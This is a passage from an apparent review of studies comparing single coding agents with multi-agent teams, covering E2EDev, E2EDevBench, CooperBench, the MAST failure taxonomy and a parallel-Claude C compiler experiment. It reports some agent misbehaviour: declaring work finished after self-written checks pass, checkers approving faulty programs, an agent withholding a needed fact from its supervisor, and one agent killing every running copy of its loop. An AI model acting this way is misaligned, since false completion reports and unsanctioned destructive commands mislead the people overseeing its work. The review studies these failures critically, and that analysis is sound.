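MetaGPT met none of the requirements with four of the six models, and 5.4% with the best one. Liu and colleagues attribute 44% of its failures to code inconsistency, such as missing files and syntax errors. In more than 43% of the code inconsistency cases, the engineer agent had not followed the architect agent's file structure. Broken import lines and unmatched symbols such as brackets made up 54% of the syntax errors. Liu and colleagues suspect that the engineer agent was distracted by its tools, because its prompt contained more than ten times as much text about using them as about writing code.

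Missing requirements made up another 25%, and incomplete or inconsistent implementations the remaining 31%. E2EDev attributes these failures to the product manager, which repeatedly rewrote or shortened the requirements instead of restating them as instructed. Such changes are especially harmful on this benchmark. If "piano-key-a" becomes "the A key" in the product manager's document, the engineer may build a working piano whose keys the test script cannot find.

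The HumanEval results support the idea that MetaGPT often breaks the agreed interface rather than the program's logic. With Qwen-Max, it solved 82.3% of the functions, so it could write correct code. On a version with more tests, its score fell to 6.1%, while every other system lost only 8 or 9 points. Harder tests can hardly explain such a steep fall. Liu and colleagues found that MetaGPT often changed the required function names and inputs during planning.

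MetaGPT also did badly in Hu and colleagues' benchmark and in Chen and colleagues' TraceDev experiment, but it passed at least some of the tests in both. Its zeros on E2EDev are good evidence that it doesn't reliably preserve a precise specification, but weaker evidence about how much of a working program it produces.

### OpenHands and SWE-agent

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues also report testing two single agents with tools, OpenHands and SWE-agent, on two of the models. Both agents met fewer requirements than the single prompt.

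| System | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cost | GPT-4o | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 48.7% | $0.015 | 46.0% | $0.016 |
| OpenHands | 43.5% | $0.021 | 39.3% | $0.062 |
| SWE-agent | 44.7% | $0.089 | 40.8% | $0.089 |
| ChatDev | 44.7% | $0.174 | 42.7% | $0.195 |

Liu and colleagues expected this, because neither agent was in its usual setting. SWE-agent repairs existing code, so they replaced its instructions with a request to build a new project. They describe OpenHands as relying on human feedback, but gave it one attempt without any. They present the two agents only as reference points. The SWE-agent costs also look unreliable, because they are identical for two models with different prices, and the same number, 0.089, is also listed as the carbon footprint in grams for both.

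Still, SWE-agent working alone tied with ChatDev on Claude Haiku 4.5, so ChatDev's shortfall can't be due simply to having several agents. Working over many steps brought little or no benefit on these tasks, with one agent or several.

### How far the result reaches

The projects are small enough to make a team unnecessary. The single prompt costs $0.016, which at GPT-4o's prices pays for about 1,000 tokens of request and 1,350 tokens of code, and that much code fits easily into one answer. Dividing work into subtasks should help most when the whole is too much for a model to handle at once. Liu and colleagues defend their choice of small projects by arguing that a system that struggles with simple web pages is unlikely to succeed with anything more complex. That is a reasonable way to judge each system's reliability, but a team could still do worse than a single prompt on small programs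 and better on large ones.

The set-up also suited some systems better than others. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompts of Self-Collaboration and MapCoder, which were designed for Python, to ask for web code, but ran ChatDev and MetaGPT unchanged. The single prompt itself told the model to act as a web developer.

Leaving ChatDev unchanged probably affected its results on E2EDev. In its released code, the completion step looks for unfinished methods only in Python files, and system testing runs a Python file called main.py. Neither step can check a web project made only of HTML, CSS and JavaScript. That left code review as ChatDev's only check on E2EDev, although completion and testing had each added more than review to its original quality score. The result is fair to the released ChatDev, since a customer who asked it for a web page would get the same reduced process, but it is a less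 fair test of the idea behind it, since a version that opened its pages in a browser might do better.

The strongest model in the test was Claude Haiku 4.5, and nobody appears to have rerun E2EDev with a stronger one. The closest later experiment on ChatDev and MetaGPT, by Chen and colleagues, used different tasks and had no single-prompt baseline. The trend across E2EDev's models gives little reason to expect that ChatDev would beat a single prompt with a stronger model. The gap shrank from about 11 points with the smallest models to 3 or 4 with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, but ChatDev still trailed.

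Newer models do much better at building whole programs, though the evidence comes from a different test. Each of the 186 tasks in *E2E-SWE* (2026) requires a complete code repository written from a specification, and the tasks cover 11 programming languages. A task counts as solved only if the whole repository passes its hidden tests, which is far stricter than E2EDev's count of individual requirements. The 13 models tested solved between 11.7% and 67.7% of tasks on one attempt. A language model reviewed the failures and judged that faults in the tasks had changed the outcome in only 2.2% of attempts. The benchmark compares backbone models rather than team designs, so its results are a baseline that a team would now have to improve on.

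## One tool-using agent against several: two studies from 2025

On E2EDev, SWE-agent working alone met as many requirements as ChatDev when both ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. But SWE-agent has file and command-line tools that ChatDev's agents lack, so the two systems differ in more than the number of agents. Two studies from November 2025 compared single agents with teams on a wider range of software tasks. One gave every design the same tools and found that a team can do slightly better than a single agent. The other let each system keep its own tools and found that teams did worse on every task.

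### Why unequal tools spoil the comparison

Zeng and colleagues argue that teams of agents generally have simpler tools than single agents because researchers who build teams mostly work on the division of labour, while those who build single agents mostly work on the tools. When Zeng's group tried ChatDev and MetaGPT on complex tasks, the agents could not freely run commands to set up their environment, which made their code worse.

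Suppose a single agent with a code runner passes 60% of the tests and a team without one passes 50%. Teamwork may have lowered the score by ten points, or it may have raised it by ten while the missing code runner lowered it by twenty. The scores fit both explanations. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a proof of this by Ao and colleagues. If two designs differ in their tools, the text they retrieve or the length of their transcripts, nobody can attribute a difference in scores to coordination.

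### Three designs on one codebase

Zeng and colleagues built their own benchmark, E2EDevBench, which is unrelated to E2EDev. It contains 50 packages from PyPI, the public index of Python software, with ten from each quarter between early 2024 and early 2025. The original packages average about 2,000 lines of code in 19 files. An agent receives only a requirements document, which a model drafted from the original code and people then corrected. Ten projects that the team examined closely had 546 requirements in total, about 55 each, compared with five in an E2EDev project.

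Agents choose their own file and function names, so the original tests cannot run on their code directly. Once a project is finished, a separate agent, which cannot change the program, rewrites the tests to fit it. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the code, the test results and the requirements, and judges three times whether each requirement is implemented. The implementation rate is the share of requirements judged implemented all three times. On the 546 requirements, Gemini's verdicts matched those of three graduate students 76% to 84% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 78% to 88% of the time.

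All three designs run on SWE-agent, with at most 200 steps per project:

- **SDAgent-Single** is one agent that reads the requirements, writes code and tests, and makes repairs until the tests pass.
- **SDAgent-DT** has a developer and a tester. The developer writes every feature without testing anything. The tester then reads the code, writes tests from the original requirements and repairs what fails.
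- **SDAgent-DDT** puts a designer in front of these two. The developer receives the designer's document along with the original requirements.

| Design | Model | Implementation rate | Pass rate | Cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.46% | 76.57% | $6.67 |
| Single | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.97% | 76.21% | $6.48 |
| Developer and tester | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.47% | 75.38% | $6.22 |
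| Developer and tester | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.50% | 79.95% | $7.05 |
| Designer, developer and tester | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.63% | 67.18% | $5.86 |
| Designer, developer and tester | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.79% | 63.27% | $4.85 |

Averaged over the two models, the developer and tester implemented 49.5% of requirements, the single agent 45.7% and the team with a designer 27.7%. The two-agent team beat the single agent by 10.5 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro but trailed it by 3 points with Flash, which is weak evidence for a general advantage. The harm from the designer is much larger and appears with both models.

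The two-agent team cost about the same as the single agent. ChatDev cost far more than a single prompt on E2EDev, but its agents converse, whereas the agents in the two-agent team hand over a folder of files once.

The pass rates differ less than the implementation rates, probably because they appear to include the tests that each team wrote for itself. An agent that leaves out a feature is unlikely to write a test for it. The agents' programs passed 93% of the tests the agents wrote but only 60% of the adapted ones.

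### Why a tester helped and a designer hurt

The single agent wrote its first test at step 12 on average, and the developer-tester team at step 28. Zeng and colleagues think that early testing distracts the single agent, which fixes the code for one failing test after another and neglects the requirements it has not started on. A developer that cannot run tests avoids this loop.

The explanation is plausible, but their own analysis of failures gives it little support. They traced only 1.9% of missed requirements to an agent forgetting information or planned tasks during a long run. The tester may also help by starting with an empty context and rereading the requirements, which lets it notice what the developer missed. Neither explanation depends on having two agents. A single agent could write all the code before testing it, then reread the requirements at the end, but they did not test this.

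When the team included a designer, the developer seems to have treated the design document as authoritative and paid less attention to the requirements. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the team with a designer wrote 13.7 files per project, compared with 6.6 for the developer and tester alone, but about the same number of lines. The design changed how the program was organised without making it do more. Tran and Kiela's inequality does not account for this loss, because the developer still had the original requirements but gave them too little weight.

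### Requirements that the agents left out

To see what went wrong, Zeng and colleagues classified 1,000 unimplemented requirements from the Gemini 2.5 Pro runs. A model proposed the labels, and people corrected them.

| Fault in the program | Share |
|---|---|
| The feature is absent | 32.4% |
| The feature is incomplete | 18.1% |
| The feature is present but wrong | 34.1% |
| Another part that it depends on is missing or faulty | 15.3% |

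Wrong code is the largest category, but missing and incomplete features together make up half the total. The agents overlooked 27.9% of these requirements when planning and misunderstood another 22.2%. Only 3.2% were technically too difficult for them.

An agent can omit a requirement without any later step revealing it. It reads a document with 55 requirements and works from a shorter plan. Its tests cover only what it has built, so they pass, and it concludes that the job is finished. Working alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped after an average of 80 of the 200 steps allowed. Flash, whose tokens are cheaper, took 153 steps and implemented more requirements for about the same money. Early stopping could also explain why the tester helped only Pro, since a second agent does work that Pro tends to skip.

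The agents were able to implement many of the requirements they missed. In three runs on Pro, the developer-tester team implemented 796 requirements every time and 526 only once. A single run implemented roughly 1,570, so only about half of its successes occurred in all three runs.

### Seven frameworks with their own tools

Yin and colleagues also gave two other kinds of task to the seven frameworks they ran on SRDD with DeepSeek-V3.1. The frameworks had to find known vulnerabilities in 115 smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) and repair 300 reported faults from SWE-bench Lite, a set of problems from real Python projects. In all three tests, they could take at most 100 steps per task.

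Only two of the seven are teams. AgentOrchestra has a planning agent that delegates to specialists in analysis, research and, for the SRDD requests, web browsing. OWL, which the CAMEL group helped develop, ran as two agents, with a user agent instructing an assistant.

| System | Type | SRDD quality | Vulnerabilities found | Faults repaired | Reported cost of the SRDD runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
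| AgentOrchestra | Team | 0.36 | 44% | 3% | $292.01 |
| OWL | Team | 0.36 | 57% | 10% | $21.05 |
| SE-Agent, first iteration | Single | 0.46 | 72% | 47% | $43.10 |
| Trae | Single | 0.40 | 62% | 51% | $48.90 |
| GPTswarm | Single | 0.45 | 78% | 5% | $13.49 |
| OpenHands | Single | 0.47 | 59% | 49% | $39.98 |
| SWE-agent | Single | 0.39 | 76% | 53% | $29.99 |

The single agents did better on average at all three tasks, though some of the gaps are small. OpenHands found two more vulnerabilities than OWL, and SWE-agent's SRDD score was only 0.03 above the teams'. AgentOrchestra wrote the most complete programs (0.86), but only 55% of them ran.

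Yin and colleagues blame the teams' results partly on planning overhead. On SRDD, the planning agent used 67% of AgentOrchestra's tokens, and the instructing agent used 93% of OWL's. They argue that the planner receives so much text from the other agents that it overthinks and makes mistakes. Some of the history doesn't fit in the context window and is lost, whereas a single agent can keep all of it. Agents also fail to notice each other's errors. AgentOrchestra spent 16.7 of its 40.2 steps per program on corrections, compared with 1.9 of 27.4 for SWE-agent.

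The study measured the token shares, but did not test how much history the teams lost or whether the loss caused their errors. A large amount of input does not by itself lead to poor work, since OpenHands read 1.26 billion input tokens on SRDD, more than three times as many as AgentOrchestra, and had the highest quality score.

The reported costs are also doubtful. The study reports $39.98 for OpenHands, but at the prices it gives, the tokens would have cost about $140 even if every input token had qualified for the discount on repeated text. It reports $292.01 for AgentOrchestra, whose tokens would have cost at most $251. AgentOrchestra may still have been the most expensive system, but probably by less than the sevenfold margin over OpenHands in the table.

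The tool confound is clearest in the repair task. An agent has to submit its repair as a patch, a list of changed lines in an exact format. The three systems that failed, AgentOrchestra, OWL and GPTswarm, had no tools for producing patches. The four systems with such tools repaired about half of the faults. GPTswarm is a single agent and repaired fewer faults than OWL. The repair scores therefore provide almost no evidence about the effect of the number of agents. Yin and colleagues recommend adding specialised tools before adding agents.

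The vulnerability result may not be general either. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (Astekin, Tun and colleagues, 2026) compared set-ups from a single query to a multi-agent workflow on five software tasks, using six open-weight models. On average, the single query was the most accurate at four tasks, and the multi-agent workflow was the most accurate at the fifth, vulnerability detection. Across all tasks, the multi-agent workflow used 6.36 times as much energy as the single query and took 6.07 times as long.

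### Context, size and independent subtasks

The two 2025 studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the best design from Zeng's group, each agent can read the complete requirements and code. AgentOrchestra's specialists work on whatever the planner passes to them. A team therefore seems to do better when agents who take over work receive the full task rather than a reduced version of it.

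The size of the task probably matters too. Most SRDD programs are short, and a repair to an existing project usually changes a few lines, so there is little work to divide among agents. A second agent has more to find in a package with 55 requirements.

Subtasks also differ in how much they depend on each other. A tester needs only the finished code and the requirements. Finding a fault and repairing it require the same understanding of the code, so if two agents split this work, one has to explain that understanding to the other. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, but several experiments from 2026 kept the tools equal and came closer to doing so.

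### Two agents with half the task each

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 652 tasks in real code repositories. Each task is to add two compatible features that usually require changes to the same code. In the solo condition, one OpenHands agent builds both. In the team condition, two OpenHands agents with the same tools build one feature each, working in separate copies of the repository and able to send each other messages. Software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

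Pairs of agents on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. Messaging each other reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise the success rate. The agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still write incompatible code. In one such case, they never discussed the values their code should use.

On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each extra agent brings an extra feature that can fail. If the agents' successes were independent, the two-agent result would imply about 57% with three agents and 47% with four, so the actual fall was steeper than independence would predict.

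The single agent and the team had the same tools here, but each agent on the team saw only its own feature. Khatua and colleagues also chose features that were likely to conflict, and even the reference solutions conflict in 77.3% of the tasks. The result applies to teams that divide interdependent work, which is harder than passing finished code to a tester.

Dividing the tools among several agents can also greatly increase token use. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) compared two reviewers of code changes built on GPT-4o mini, a single agent with every tool and a team whose members had one specialised tool each. The team used almost ten times as many tokens, 35,031 per review against 3,667. Model judges found that 97.8% of the single agent's reviews asked for a concrete improvement, compared with 79.6% of the team's. The team's reviews were fully accurate more often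 (74.9% against 63.6%).

### One agent with and without subagents

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) is the closest match in both tools and context. It compares Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, working alone with Codex allowed to start up to 20 subagents. The subagents run on the same model, use the same tools and work at the same time in one shared folder. By contrast, the parallel agents that wrote a C compiler in an Anthropic experiment each had their own copy of the code.

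The tasks come from two benchmarks. In NL2Repo, the agent writes a Python library from a written specification, much as in E2EDevBench. In ProgramBench, the agent rebuilds an existing program and can run the original to compare results. The scores are the percentage of hidden tests passed, averaged over 30 randomly drawn tasks from each benchmark.

| Tasks and model | Score, single agent | Score, with subagents | Cost, single agent | Cost, with subagents |
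|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7 | 70.6 | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2 | 77.4 | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5 | 71.0 | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5 | 84.2 | $5.50 | $14.30 |

Adding subagents raised scores by 1.2 to 4.7 points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. For the same money, the single agent did as well or better. The gains are also uncertain, because two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average. More than half of the largest gain comes from one program, on which the single agent scored 13.0 and the team scored 87.7.

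Subagents helped more on hard tasks. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, they added 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Lyu and colleagues read 17 of GPT-5.6 Sol's solo runs on these tasks. In every one, the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed, while many hidden tests still failed. Zeng's group suspected the same early stopping in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

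They then added a few lines to the single agent's prompt, telling it to try out the original program thoroughly before writing any code and to check its own program against the results. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this raised the score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%, whereas subagents had raised the cost by 275%. The instruction did little for the two newer models, and GPT-6.1 Sol already worked for longer before it stopped.

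Starting a new conversation also helped without any subagents. On three long tasks, Lyu and colleagues took a single agent's unfinished program and either resumed the old conversation or began a new one from the same code. The new conversation was ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons, although the final scores were usually close. This supports the idea that Zeng's tester benefited from its empty context.

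A smaller test on another product, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, gave mixed results. Subagents raised the average score on ten ProgramBench tasks from 90.7 to 95.5, at 3.1 times the cost. On ten NL2Repo tasks the average fell from 94.4 to 90.5, mainly because the team left out helper code that the tests needed on one task.

A team can also leave necessary work undone because it isn't part of any subagent's assignment. In a separate run, a Codex agent wrote the core of an interpreter for the programming language Lua and gave each of the nine standard libraries to a subagent. The single agent passed 76 tests that the team failed. For 69 of them, the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, and no agent had provided that access.

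## MAST: what goes wrong in the records of agent teams

To explain a failure like the Lua team's, someone has to read the execution record, which holds the messages, commands and outputs of a run, because a test score alone does not show the cause.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined the records of seven agent frameworks and sorted the faults into 14 types, which they call the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Two of the frameworks are ChatDev and MetaGPT. The others repair code, solve maths problems, operate apps or act as general assistants.

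### From reading records to counting faults

Six annotators first read 150 records without a fixed list of faults, noting what went wrong and grouping similar notes until new records stopped adding new types. Three of them then labelled the same five records independently, to see whether the definitions were clear enough for different people to use in the same way. At first they were not. Agreement was only 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

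κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two readers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two readers each find a certain fault in 20 of 100 records and agree on 96. By chance they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 of the records, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.88. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

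The annotators rewrote, split and merged the definitions, then labelled two new sets of five records. Kappa was 0.92 on one set and 0.84 on the other, which averages to the 0.88 that the paper reports. That agreement is high, but it was measured on only ten records.

OpenAI's o1 did the large-scale labelling, with the definitions and some worked examples in its prompt. Its kappa against the human labels was 0.77. It missed 23% of the faults that the experts had marked, and about one in six of the faults it marked were ones the experts had not. The full collection has 1,642 records. Because of the labelling errors, small differences between the shares below mean little.

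### The 14 types

| Type of fault | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **System design** | | **44.2%** |
| Disobeying the task | The result breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| Disobeying the role | An agent acts outside its job | 1.5% |
| Step repetition | An agent redoes finished work | 15.7% |
| Loss of conversation history | An agent forgets recent exchanges | 2.8% |
| Unaware of stopping conditions | An agent carries on when it should stop | 12.4% |
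| **Misalignment between agents** | | **32.3%** |
| Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without reason | 2.2% |
| No request for clarification | An agent guesses at missing information | 6.8% |
| Task derailment | The work drifts away from the goal | 7.4% |
| Withholding information | An agent keeps back something another needs | 0.85% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards a colleague's message | 1.9% |
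| Mismatch of reasoning and action | An agent plans one thing and does another | 13.2% |
| **Checking and stopping** | | **23.5%** |
| Premature termination | The work ends before the goal is met | 6.2% |
| No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | A check passes a faulty result | 9.1% |

The percentages are shares of all labelled faults, and one record can contain several faults. Step repetition accounts for about one label in six, but this does not mean that it caused one project in six to fail. The totals also depend on the mix of frameworks and tasks. For example, AppWorld's app-operating agents often stopped too early, while the general assistant OpenManus tended to repeat steps.

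*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still gives the group shares as 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, which come from an earlier version of the MAST paper.

### Faults in ChatDev's records

Several of the clearest examples come from ChatDev. A user asked for a two-player chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4", but ChatDev produced one that takes board coordinates. Even if the game was playable, it broke a stated requirement, so the fault counts as disobeying the task.

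In another project, the user asked for a version of Wordle, a game in which players have six attempts to guess a five-letter word that changes daily. ChatDev wrote a program with a fixed list of words. The request had not ruled that out, so Cemri and colleagues changed the prompt to explicitly ask for no fixed word bank. ChatDev used a fixed list again and introduced new errors.

The role fault occurred in the design phase, when the CPO sometimes took over the CEO's job and decided the product's direction alone. ChatDev's design makes this somewhat more likely because either agent can end the conversation.

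Verification also failed on a chess program. ChatDev's checking agents accepted it because it compiled, without testing whether it followed the rules of chess, and it allowed illegal moves. ChatDev has both a review and a test phase, so the fault was in what those phases checked. The E2EDev experts, counting by hand, similarly found many features that were present but wrong in their details.

In one AppWorld record, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in to an account and gave it an email address as the username. The phone agent had read that the username must be a phone number, but it did not tell the supervisor. The supervisor did not ask why the login had failed, and the attempts continued until the task failed, although one message about the username would have solved the problem.

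### Repairing ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues then tried to remove such faults from ChatDev, using GPT-4o throughout. They tested each version on ProgramDev, a set of 32 requests for small programs such as a chess game, and on HumanEval, a set of problems that each ask for a short function.

The first repair changed only the role prompts. The CPO had ended discussions before the agents had dealt with all the constraints, so the new prompts let only the senior agent in a conversation end it. They also told the checking agents to look for unusual cases specific to the task.

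The second repair changed the workflow so that it could loop back to earlier phases. The workflow ended only when the CTO agent confirmed that the program satisfied all the review comments, or after a maximum number of rounds.

| Version of ChatDev | ProgramDev | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| New role prompts | 34.4% | 90.3% |
| New workflow | 40.6% | 91.5% |

On ProgramDev this means 8, 11 and 13 correct programs out of 32. These numbers are small. Even if the final version solved all eight of the original's tasks and five others, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided about 6% of the time. The paper also gives two accounts of the last repair. An appendix describes the loop and the CTO's approval, while the main text attributes the same 15.6-point gain to an added check against the task's high-level aim. Both changes make the team check more before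 it stops, but a developer who wanted to copy the repair would need to know which one produced the gain.

Cemri and colleagues conclude that better prompts are not enough, because two thirds of the programs still failed after the prompt repair, the workflow change added a further gain, and a clearer request did not fix Wordle. The conclusion is reasonable for ChatDev, where a reviewer cannot send the project back to an earlier phase, whatever its instructions, unless the software allows it. But 59% of programs were still wrong after the workflow change, so on this evidence better organisation is not enough either.

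Their other repair experiment gave a different result. On school maths problems with GPT-4, a better prompt raised the AG2 team's accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%, while a new arrangement with a solver, a coder and a verifier reached only 85.50%. With GPT-4o the two repairs were about equal, at 89.00% and 88.83%, up from 84.25%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) does not treat the repairs as general advice and notes that the systems were benchmark frameworks, not products in use.

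Later accounts overstate the contrast between changing prompts and changing structure. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) attribute gains of up to about 15.6% to prompt changes and up to 53% to structural changes. But the 15.6 is ChatDev's total gain in percentage points, including the gain from the new workflow, and amounts to a relative increase of 62.5%. The 53% comes from a tutorial by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) on a simple system built with LangChain, a toolkit for agents. The two figures cannot be ranked without knowing whether the 53% is a relative increase or a gain in percentage points.

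### Would better models remove the faults?

Cemri and colleagues expect that better models alone will not remove all 14 types of failure. They compare agent teams to human organisations, in which capable people can still fail badly if the structure is poor. Their repairs fit this view, because results improved with the same backbone model. The idea is older than language models. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) note in *Beyond the Leaderboard* that researchers on earlier kinds of software agents had already identified communication rules and coordination overhead as central problems.

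The strongest support comes from faults that no single agent can see. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), eight agents each carried out one step of a calculation. All ten runs failed over whether to round after every step or once at the end. Even if every agent did its arithmetic perfectly, the answer would still be wrong, because no agent was responsible for the rounding rule. A single agent doing all eight steps would at least apply one rule throughout.

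Organisation also matters with much newer models. Khatua and colleagues found that pairs of agents did worse than one agent on CooperBench. *Relic* (2026) reports that in later runs with GPT-5.5, two equal agents again did worse than one, but a team with a lead agent and shared notes did better than one. CooperBench (2026) describes how the equal pairs failed. In 32% of cases, they copied each other's code until both had the same version, which contained only one of the two features. The lead agent resolved most conflicts, but its merging became a new source of failure, with broken or partial merges making up 87% of the team's remaining failures.

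*OrchestraBench* (2026) deliberately inserted five of the faults into the prompts of a Claude agent working through a chain of calculations. Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 all recovered fully from tool errors, but none ever recovered from a polluted context or from acting too early. This is good evidence that some faults, once they occur, are hard for both strong and weak models to recover from, though it doesn't show how often a stronger model would cause them itself.

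The case against rests first on a comparison of models in the same set-up. Sebin and colleagues, who include several of MAST's creators, labelled 310 records of an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. The agent found 75.5% of what it should have found with Gemini 3 Flash, 28.6% with Kimi K2 and 12.4% with GPT-OSS-120B. No change to ChatDev's organisation had an effect of that size. Failed runs contained 2.6 types of failure on average with Gemini and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B lost its conversation history in 24% of runs, and Gemini never did.

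These records also give reason to doubt that MAST measures faults specific to teams. The system was a single agent with tools, yet it showed faults from all three groups. In 94% of GPT-OSS-120B's runs, the agent's actions did not match its reasoning, a fault that MAST classes as misalignment between agents. Of MAST's 14 types, only withholding information and ignoring another agent's input strictly need a second agent, and together they make up less than 3% of the labels. Teamwork can also cause the other types, as when an agent repeats a step because no other agent told it the step was done. But the percentages don't show which faults came from teamwork and which a lone agent would also make, and MAST has no matching single-agent records for comparison.

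Not every labelled fault is harmful. Step repetition, the most common type, appeared in more than 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs, because checking a system twice is often sensible. Incorrect verification is much more closely tied to failure. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), it appeared in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. In the same paper, Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, abandoned its stated plan in more than half of its runs. Sebin and colleagues recommend that an agent stop only after a tool confirms the result, for example by showing that an alert has cleared. EvoMAC's results support this, since running real tests helped far more than an agent's critique.

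### Later evidence on teams

If organisation were the main cause of failures, changing it should reduce them fairly reliably. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested this on debates, in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. They classified 3,211 failed debates. In 94.9% the agents failed to recover from a mistake, and in 83.4% they went wrong in reaching agreement, most often by agreeing too early. Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35%, so the difference was that nobody corrected the errors in the failed ones.

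Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and giving them explicit roles had no detectable effect. A supervisor stopped agents from switching back and forth between answers, but did not make the final answer right more often. Access to a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require linking facts. Agents agreed early and ignored corrections about as often whichever model they used.

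That last result fits Cemri and colleagues' prediction, but the others fit poorly with their emphasis on organisation. The debates are only a rough guide to software teams, because they included short coding tasks but no agents working together on a program through shared files. The debating agents also ran on open-weight models no larger than GPT-OSS-120B, so the results don't show whether the pattern holds for the strongest current models.

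Newer models still have trouble coordinating. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast often failed at simple cooperative games. In one game, two agents had to cross a bridge without collapsing it, and a hand-written aid left each waiting for the other to go first.

On the other side, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, found that the advantage of teams over single agents shrinks as models improve. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found the same for a planner paired with an executor, and concluded that the pair mainly made up for weaknesses in the model. Both results concern whether a team is worth having, and a better model could make a team unnecessary without fixing the faults a team would have.

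The effect of organising agents as a team also depends on the model, which makes it hard to blame either one for a failure. *DrugCoding* (2026) ran one scientific programming system as a single agent and as a team, on seven model configurations. The team averaged 97.35% and the single agent 96.79%. The team did better with four configurations, including GPT-5.6 Sol, where it raised the score from 92.16% to 98.40%, and worse with three, including Claude Sonnet 5. Without GPT-5.6 Sol, the team would have averaged about 0.4 points less than the single agent.

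## The C compiler experiment: parallel agents sharing one repository

Most of the teams described so far pass work along in messages, and many of the faults that Cemri and colleagues labelled arise in those exchanges. In early 2026 Anthropic tried a team whose agents exchange almost no messages. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked at the same time on one shared codebase and wrote a compiler for the programming language C, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how he organised the work, and Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) dates that account to 5 February.

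### A loop, a repository and a folder of claims

The software that runs each agent is a few lines long. It runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an endless loop, starting a new session with the same prompt each time one ends. The prompt states the goal and tells the agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, decide what to do next and carry on until the result is perfect. One agent accidentally ended its own loop with a command that killed every running copy of the program the loop ran in.

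The sixteen loops each had a separate container, an isolated environment on a computer, and they shared one repository managed by Git. Git is a version-control system, which records every change to a set of files and can merge changes made in separate copies. One session goes like this:

1. The agent copies the shared repository into its container.
2. It claims a task by adding a text file to a folder named current_tasks. An agent that wants to handle C's "if" statements adds parse_if_statement.txt.
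3. It writes code and runs the tests.
4. It fetches the other agents' latest changes, merges them with its own, sends the result to the shared repository and deletes its claim.
5. The loop opens a new session in a fresh container.

The claims work because Git rejects changes from a copy that is out of date. If two agents claim the same task, the slower one has to fetch the latest version, finds the other agent's file there and picks another task. Merge conflicts were frequent, and the agents resolved them without help.

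Carlini used no orchestrator and gave the agents no other way to communicate. Each agent chose its own work, usually whatever problem seemed most obvious. Each session started with no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini prompted the agents to keep detailed notes on the project's state in the repository. Agents stuck on a bug often kept a list of the approaches that had failed. ChatDev's long-term memory would not include such a list, because it keeps only the decisions and the current program.

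Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. The finished compiler has 100,000 lines, so each line cost about 20 cents. At roughly ten tokens per line, the program is about 1 million tokens long, less than 1% of what the agents wrote. The rest was reasoning, commands, notes and code that the agents later replaced.

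### Tests as the judge of progress

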